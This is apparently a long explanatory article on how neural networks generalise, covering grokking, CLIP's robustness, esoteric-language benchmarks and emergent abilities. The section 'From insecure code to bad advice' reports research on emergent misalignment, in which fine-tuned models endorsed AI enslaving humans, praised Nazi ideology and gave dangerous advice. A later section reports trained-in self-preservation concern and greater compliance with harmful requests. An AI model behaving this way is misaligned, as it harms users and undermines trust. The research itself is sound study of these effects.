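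A third version, which calculates each movement from the distances and relative motion between the bodies, had the lowest error when forecasting positions on ordinary orbits, 0.063 square AU against 0.140 for the version with the extra training goal. The order reversed at an eccentricity of 0.75, which only about 1 per cent of the training orbits exceed, and on forecasts of 400 steps. Choosing a network by its accuracy on ordinary orbits would have led to worse forecasts in both cases.

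### Language models and altered laws

General language models have read about Newton's law many times, so their problem is instead to recognise when it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the star at the origin. The prompt also gave a number for ten of those moments and asked for the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces.

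Simple arithmetic is enough to solve the published example. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), the squared distance from the star is 728.3 and the given number is 0.00002908, so their product is 0.0212. The next labelled point gives the same product. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing number, such as 0.0000323 at (−20.28, −15.66). Most of the models' answers were nevertheless poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The test was small, with only five solar systems per model, and all three models are now old.

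Later tests let language models run experiments and write programs. These tests also change the physical laws so that memory alone isn't enough. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored a simulated two-dimensional world and correctly found that gravity there weakens as 1/r, but it missed a second, uniform force and failed the task.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 118 problems from current research, with new terms added to the published formulas. A model that recovers only the published formula scores 50, one that also finds most of the new terms scores 75, and one that finds all of them scores 100. GPT-6 averaged 72, compared with 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58 for GPT-5.5.

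Huang and colleagues also had the models propose formulas for real data, and judged separately how well each formula predicted new measurements and whether it met the scientific requirements of the problem. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6 per cent of cases, counting ties in validity as half. One model's most accurate formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

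## A small network that learns modular addition, long after memorising the examples

The orbit transformer made excellent predictions without learning Newton's law, but small networks trained on arithmetic with remainders did learn a general rule. Researchers have examined the inner workings of one to see how the rule works. The network first memorised its training examples, then suddenly began to get new ones right after much more training.

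### Half a table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number from 0 to 96 that, when multiplied by y, leaves a remainder of x after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The transformer trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and was tested on the other half. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network started with no information that 49 comes after 48.

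The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to get nearly all the entries right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Most practitioners would have stopped training much earlier, because a network that fits its training data perfectly but fails on held-out data usually keeps failing.

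The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In another table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries. In that range, each percentage point of the table removed from the training set made training take 40 to 50 per cent longer, so removing five points would make it take five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose roughly together.

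On some tables, the networks did not generalise within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed even when they trained on 95 per cent of the entries. Early in training, a network that will grok and one that never will can both score perfectly on the training entries and no better than guessing on the rest.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds after grokking. Their single-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles.

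The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus. To add 2 and 4 modulo 5, place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Then 2 is at x = 144° and 4 is at y = 288°. The network doesn't store the angles themselves but their cosines and sines, which it combines using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

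The first gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (0.588 × −0.951) = 0.309, and the second gives (0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.951. These are the cosine and sine of 72°, the position of 1, and 2 + 4 is 1 modulo 5. The network doesn't have to subtract 5, because a full turn of the circle leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

It then gives each possible answer a score. If z is the angle of an answer, the score is cos(x + y − z), which equals cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z. It is highest when z matches the sum:

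| Possible answer | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.31 |
| 1 | 72° | 1.00 |
| 2 | 144° | 0.31 |
| 3 | 216° | −0.81 |
| 4 | 288° | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, and the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from several circles. On each circle, it multiplies all the angles by a fixed whole number, the circle's *frequency*. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

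Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. The rest of the output was therefore making the network's predictions slightly worse. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

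Only 56 distinct frequencies are possible, so this is a sparse rule, the kind that would explain why a network handles the yellow pixel. But the rule is sparse only when described in frequencies. It still depends on both input numbers, and nobody programmed the network to represent them as waves.

### Progress before the leap

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to see how far the rule had developed at earlier stages of training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the rule develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised examples and rises as it comes to rely on the rule.

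| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, the network gradually replaces memorisation with the rule, though this doesn't show in the ordinary scores. The rule is largely in place before the test loss drops.

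The test loss stays high because the memorised material still interferes. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the rule adds 4 points to the right answer and the memorised material adds 6 points to a wrong one, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the rule's contribution grows to 5 and the memorised material's shrinks to 4, the network gets the pair right, although neither contribution has changed much. In the last phase, the network's parameters shrink sharply as the memorised material disappears, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

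This is probably the clearest example of a sudden improvement with gradual change underneath, but the two measures that show the gradual change would not have helped anyone forecast the jump. Both require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as usual for such measures, which researchers derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier copies of the model.

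### Why the rule replaces the memory

A network with a perfect score on its training pairs seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the reason to *weight decay*, a common addition to training that penalises large parameters. Training then reduces

loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its loss by becoming more confident, which means giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores generally need larger parameters, and those increase the penalty. So training favours whichever *circuit* (a part of the network that carries out one computation) produces high scores with small parameters. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

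A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example. The penalty for the rule stays the same however many examples there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising adds 0.01 to the penalty for each example and the rule adds 15 in total. Memorising 1,000 examples adds 10, which is less than the rule adds, but memorising 3,000 adds 30, which is more. The two penalties are equal at 1,500 examples, the *critical dataset size*. Grokking happens above this size if the network also learns to memorise faster than it learns the rule, so that it memorises first and the rule replaces memorisation later.

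This account makes predictions that nobody had tested. One is that a network that has already grokked should revert to memorising if training continues on a set smaller than the critical size, because memorising is then more efficient than the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113 until the networks got every sum right, then continued on part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted sums collapsed almost to zero, which they call *ungrokking*. The networks went back to memorising even though the smaller set contained nothing new and the rule already gave the right answer to every sum in it.

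The collapse also happened at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them. This happened in at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. In one of these, accuracy on unseen pairs rose late in training, but only to 83 per cent.

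These results are impressive because most explanations of neural networks come after the fact. But the theory has an obvious gap, since Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also do not explain why the network learns the rule more slowly than the individual examples.

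### Rival explanations

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the overall size of a network's parameters. Large parameters let a network fit its training data easily, but it does well on new data only when they are neither too large nor too small. If training starts with large parameters, the network fits its examples at once and generalises only after the parameters have slowly shrunk. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tables. Varma and colleagues accept the explanation for images and similar data, where large starting parameters would delay the general solution, but they think the delay in arithmetic has some other cause.

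Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. They could also induce it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. They suspect it can occur in any learner that searches for a solution by weighing error against complexity. On this view, competition between circuits is one case of this more general process.

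More recent work on which networks grok has found that some generalise without delay even when they have enough room to memorise their training examples. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this capacity by training transformers on random answers, which contain no rule to find, and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half the table for division modulo 113 amounts to roughly 43,000 bits, so a network with 55,000 parameters should be able to memorise it. Networks well above that size still generalised without any delay.

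Song and Ye's explanation is a race. They timed how long a network of each size took to memorise random answers and how long it took to generalise on the real table. Memorising took about

12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data fill. When the data fill half the capacity, this comes to about 3,100 epochs, and when they fill a tenth, only 37. Larger networks therefore memorise much faster. Their speed at generalising improves less, so above a certain size memorising comes first and the delay appears. The size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which grokking began, though it was consistently somewhat off.

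They also used the race to forecast, from tables with moduli up to 139, that no size of network would grok reliably beyond a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. This is a modest success, but they predicted where a sudden improvement would and wouldn't occur from smaller cases alone.

### Grokking in language models

Unlike the small network, a language model usually sees each text about once in pretraining, so it has little chance to memorise a fixed set of examples and then keep training on them. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. They then compared when texts were memorised with the model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming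 and general knowledge.

The test scores tended to rise well after the loss on related training texts had levelled off. Different kinds of text reached this stage at different times, with longer delays for harder material, so there was no single leap. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks in each layer. During the delay, related texts began to take more similar routes through these sub-networks. Li, Fan and Zhou think this happens because the model is finding structure that the texts share.

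The comparison with arithmetic is loose, however, because a model can have a low loss on a text before training on it if it has learned from similar texts. Memorisation as measured here therefore partly reflects generalisation. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that each saved copy of OLMoE went through some fine-tuning before the tests, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone.

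Muckatira and colleagues designed a cleaner test with much smaller models, of 35 to 130 million parameters. The models had to pick the grammatical sentence from an almost identical pair, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The researchers separated cases whose crucial phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not. On five points of grammar, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. Randomly dividing the same sentences rarely produced as large a gap. There was no gap on a sixth point of grammar.

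This is good evidence that models handle familiar phrases before they can apply the grammar more widely. It's weaker evidence for grokking, since phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which any learner would master earlier. The experiment also lasted only 2,000 steps, so the delays were far smaller than the thousandfold delay in division modulo 97. More striking examples of abrupt learning in language models involve copying patterns.

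### The same table, but not a new modulus

Grokking is not OOD generalisation, although it looks like a leap beyond the data, because the held-out pairs are a random sample of the same table. The network can't apply the rule to another table. 60 + 60 is 7 modulo 113 but 23 modulo 97, and the network has no input for the modulus. Its circles divide into 113 steps because every training example required that. It also can't do ordinary addition, since it has no symbol for 120. Even within the table, it needs examples of each number. If no training sum contained a 2, the network would never have learned where to place 2 on the circles.

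Nanda and colleagues' network has a correct and general method for the addition table of one modulus, but the method does not extend beyond that table. A person who understands modular addition can change the modulus at once. Whether the network understands addition is partly a matter of definition, but this limit is the important point for predicting its behaviour.

### From insecure code to bad advice

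Fine-tuning a large language model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks in ways no one intended. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also sometimes responded to harmless questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice.

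Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this effect more fully in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and call it *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values, compared with none of the original model's. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time. Others have since repeated the experiment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found it in two large Qwen models.

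Fine-tuning on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for such code, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the apparent intention behind the answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model told to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666. This fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers too, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

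As with the red pixel, the training data don't determine which rule the model learns. The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code and otherwise behave as before" and "be harmful to the user". Efficiency might explain why models often learn the broader rule, as it does in modular addition. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind because the broad solution uses parameters more efficiently and is more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the training schedule in the hope of reaching a narrower solution, but found no convincing case of a model that fitted the examples as well and behaved better elsewhere.

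The parallel with grokking covers only this preference for the broader solution. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports two tests of a closer connection. Removing weight decay did not change how misalignment developed, and training for longer produced no late jump in misalignment.

How broad the effect really is remains in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths matched, the quick cure disappeared. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment fades with distance from the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal numbers for each of 822 test prompts resembled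 those for the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the later answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. (A rank correlation is 1 or −1 when one quantity always rises or falls with the other, and 0 when there is no consistent relation.)

They also rewrote training sets in a different format while keeping the content the same, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. If the models had simply adopted an evil character, the format should have mattered much less.

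### Forecasting the spread

Distance indicates where a known side effect will be strong. It is harder to predict which side effects a given kind of training will have. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, attempted this in October 2026 with 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models towards one trait at a time, using 50 example answers, and measured how the other 23 changed. Then they compared these changes with forecasts from several sources:

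| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

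The best forecast came from running the experiment on another model. A developer could therefore try a dataset on a cheap model first, but this doesn't explain the side effects. The third row suggests that many of them have little to do with the trait in question. Almost any fine-tuning of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, pushed its behaviour back towards that of its pretrained version, as if undoing part of its later training.

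Some of the side effects would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology, since cooperative people tend to be kind. Training a model to claim that it is sentient made it more concerned about self-preservation.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and trait only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their training answers also never showed one trait in isolation. An answer written to be cooperative may be eager to please as well, and a model that learns both traits from it has generalised less than it seems.

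## CLIP and the question of whether wide training data leave anything outside

One way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to widen the training data until few inputs are unfamiliar. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to show that this works. Researchers have since retrained it on altered data to find out where its success came from.

Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "rocking chair". CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. Its training task, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, was to pick out which of 32,768 snippets of text belonged to a given image. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase that fits the image best. Researchers can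 therefore test CLIP on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labelled examples.

OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that has the same ImageNet score:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected version of the same test) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
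| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (odd angles and backgrounds) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row overstates CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101, because its images were selected for being misclassified by ResNet-50, a closely related model. The other rows don't have this bias, and CLIP's lead on drawings and renditions is very large.

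A raw score on drawings partly reflects general skill. *Effective robustness* removes this part with a fitted curve, as Boglioni and colleagues did for language models. Here the curve, β, predicts a network's accuracy on another test set, acc₂, from its accuracy on ImageNet, acc₁, and researchers fit it to ordinary ImageNet-trained networks. The effective robustness of a new network f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

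If ResNet-101 lies on the curve, CLIP's effective robustness is 60.2 − 25.2 = 35 points on drawings and about 6 points on ImageNet-V2.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the *contrastive* objective, which rewards a network for matching an image with its own text rather than another image's.

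To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained some networks on these photographs paired with the text, as CLIP was, and others on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both kinds were about equally robust, and much less robust than CLIP. Starting from the text-reading half of OpenAI's finished model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

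They also did the reverse, keeping varied images and discarding most of the language. They trained one network in CLIP's way on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. Another network learned first from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and then learned labels from the captions that contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The first network scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the OOD tests, and the second scored 35.7 and 18.8 per cent. Both had clearly higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

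The evidence for the other explanations was weaker. Contrastive training on ImageNet's own images produced little or no effective robustness. In over a hundred trials with different phrases, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Earlier studies had also found that randomly removing images from a training set lowers a network's accuracy but leaves it on the same curve. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

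Their own networks were far weaker than CLIP, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs. The conclusion does not establish which feature of the distribution helps. Varied photographs might teach a network to recognise objects in any style, or the 400 million images might simply include many drawings.

### Removing similar drawings, then all drawings

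OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers who want to study the effect of removing some training images use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with text. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1 per cent of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69 per cent of the duplicated drawings but only 35 per cent of those least like anything in LAION.

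They then made LAION as unlike the test drawings as ImageNet is. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8 per cent on the drawings, down from 50.2. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14 per cent. Effective robustness therefore fell from about 36 points to about 31, or about 85 per cent of its original value.

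Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a gap in their design, which weakens what looked like strong evidence that varied data produce real OOD generalisation. Deleting the dog drawings most similar to a test drawing still leaves many drawings of cats and chairs, and a network could combine their style with what it has learned about dogs from photographs. They doubted that anyone could build a fair test by removing every drawing, because it was unclear whether, for instance, a tattoo in a photograph should count as a drawing.

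A year later, several of the same researchers tried it anyway in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, calling an image natural if it kept fine texture, as a photograph does, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and paintings. They then used classifiers trained on these labels to sort the whole collection. At least 6.4 per cent of the images left after the 2023 deletions, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

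Researchers assembled 57 million natural images with almost no renditions among them, trained CLIP on these, and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
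| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions drops by more than half when the training set contains none. The random sample also contains many images of mixed style, such as collages, but they can't be the main reason for its higher score, because the set in the middle row does just as well without them. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images was only about 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart on most rendition tests.

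The model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness on the unusual photographs in ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 as one trained on the full mixture. Training on photographs also helped a little with drawings. A score of 17.8 per cent is far better than guessing among hundreds of labels, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

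So most of CLIP's success with drawings came from training on drawings. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) fits this account. It found that networks trained on ImageNet labels beat CLIP on most robustness tests except ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, though those networks had the advantage of being trained on the categories in the tests. OpenAI had also noticed that CLIP did poorly on images unlike its training data. CLIP could read text in many pictures, but it recognised only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, on which people score 99.75 per cent.

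### When a shortcut stops paying

Wide training data can also help a model handle inputs outside those data. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well on the training distribution but relies on a pattern that fails elsewhere. Variety can expose a shortcut directly. If half the training photographs of cats and dogs had a yellow corner pixel, the switching rule would get all of those wrong, and training would eliminate it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that variety can counter even a shortcut that never fails in training.

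Their models, most of them transformers of about 90 million parameters, learned to continue a pattern from one example. After "cup tree cup, lamp road" the right answer is "lamp", because the third word repeats the first. After "cup tree tree, lamp road" it is "road", because the third word repeats the second. (The real tokens were arbitrary symbols.)

In the most biased version, half of the vocabulary, including "cup" and "lamp", appeared only in the first role during training, and the other half, including "tree" and "road", appeared only in the second. A model could then succeed without comparing any words, by memorising which half each word belonged to and looking up the third word. For the test, Li and Webb swapped the halves, so that "tree" and "road" took the first role. The memorised lists then gave the wrong answer, but comparing the words still worked.

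With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models were almost perfect on the familiar roles but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed both tests, although the shortcut fitted their training data just as well. Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking probably applies here too, because the memorised lists grow with the vocabulary and the rule doesn't.

Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the models, using versions of the task without the bias. They averaged a model's internal numbers at the third word over many prompts of each pattern, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's numbers for a new prompt. If the model represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. They measured this when each model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With 50 tokens the answer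 never switched, with 100 it switched in 5 per cent of cases, and with 500 or more it nearly always did. Increasing the number of patterns from two to ten, with 100 tokens, raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent.

Larger models did not learn the rule sooner. With 50 tokens, the standard model took about 6.5 times as long to learn the rule as to become accurate, a delay much like grokking. A model with 0.5 million parameters learned the rule as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity to learn the shortcut. Learning the rule didn't require a transformer, since a plain network without attention heads learned it from varied data, though in about twice as many steps.

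These are toy tasks, and Li and Webb don't know how far the result extends to large language models. But it may help explain CLIP's uneven robustness. Millions of photographs show objects from many angles and against many backgrounds, so a classifier that relies on the background will often be wrong. But nearly all of them show realistic textures, so a classifier can rely on fur to recognise cats in photographs, though not in line drawings. If so, a network trained on varied data learns to ignore only the features that vary. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models trained without renditions.

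### The same problems in obscure programming languages

For present language models, it's harder to find a task outside the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), first published in March 2026, tests models on esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and hardly anyone uses. In principle, these languages can express any program that Python can. The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and a program must pass six tests to count as correct. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language and tried five ways of prompting them, some of which let a model see the result of running its program and try again up to five times.

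| Language | Public projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck (eight commands) | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace (only spaces, tabs and line breaks count) | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 (commands on a two-dimensional grid) | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda (functions applied to functions) | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare (programs in the form of plays) | 11 | 2.5% |

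GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of 80 problems (11.2 per cent). In the esoteric languages, the models solved problems only from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, an earlier study of four other languages, had found examples more useful. Sharma and Chopra note that examples nearly doubled the score in Pyth in that study, from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent, and attribute this to Pyth's resemblance to Python.

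The comparison shows that skill in Python didn't carry over, but it can't show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity. These languages are difficult by design, and an experienced programmer would also find a sorting program harder to write in Brainfuck than in Python. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, even though it has more projects on GitHub than Befunge-98.

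Three months later, the results had changed. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents on problems from the benchmark in four of the languages. Coding agents are models that can edit files, run programs and keep their work between attempts. Vaughan (2026), in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, a blog post about the study, reports that the six scored between 73 and 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of ordinary programming, but that the best and worst agents were 88.4 points apart on the esoteric languages. The best must therefore have scored at least 88.4 per cent on them.

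The strongest agents mostly avoided writing in the obscure language. They wrote a program in a familiar language that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge code, then ran the output and corrected the generator. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, scores in those two languages fell. Written advice about the method barely helped the other agents, but ready-made helper code improved the scores of the mid-ranking ones. The agents had more tools than the models in March, so better models account for only part of the gain. Still, the agents did cope with unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. Scores for models that had to write the code directly gave little indication of this ability.

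### When the training data are secret

Showing that an input lies outside a model's training distribution requires knowing what the training data contain. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own check that CLIP's training images did not overlap too much with the tests. LAION is only a stand-in for those images. A CLIP model of the same design scores 49.4 per cent on drawings when trained on LAION and 42.3 per cent when trained on OpenAI's images, but on ImageNet-A the LAION version scores lower, at 21.6 per cent compared with 31.4. The two collections must differ in ways that affect performance, and only OpenAI can examine both.

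Sharma and Chopra can't see the training data of the models they test either, so they use the GitHub counts as a substitute. These counts leave out manuals, forum posts and any practice problems that a company generates itself. Sharma and Chopra argue that no company would generate such problems, because the languages have no commercial value. That is plausible for models built before the benchmark existed, but a well-known benchmark can give companies a reason to generate them. The benchmark's problems and tests are also now public, so later models may have trained on them.

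Without access to the training data, researchers cannot tell whether a high score comes from generalisation or from similar training examples, or whether a low score comes from unfamiliarity or from a hard task. The removal experiments avoid this problem by retraining the same model with and without the material in question, but this requires access to the data and the computing power to retrain the model.

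Even with full access to the training data, researchers have to decide where one kind of input ends and another begins. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues set their classifiers to be right 98 per cent of the time, they could classify only 36 per cent of LAION's images as either natural or renditions, and the rest remained ambiguous.

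## Arithmetic and other sudden gains on benchmarks

Language models have gone from failing some tasks to doing them well when the main difference was size. The best-known case is arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave versions of the model a few solved sums and then asked them to solve new ones. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got every two-digit addition right and 80 per cent of three-digit additions. The paper noted a significant jump between this version and the next largest, with 13 billion parameters. The largest version still got only 25.5 per cent of four-digit additions and 9.3 per cent of five-digit additions right, according to a survey on GPT-3 (2022).

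*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that it calls *emergent*, meaning that they appear only in larger models and could not have been predicted from smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against model size, scores stay near the level of random guessing up to some size and then rise well above that level.

One of their curves comes from a test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at every size below 68 billion. Another curve shows MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than that, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues list the size at which each ability first appeared:

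| Ability | Model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU (30 subjects) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
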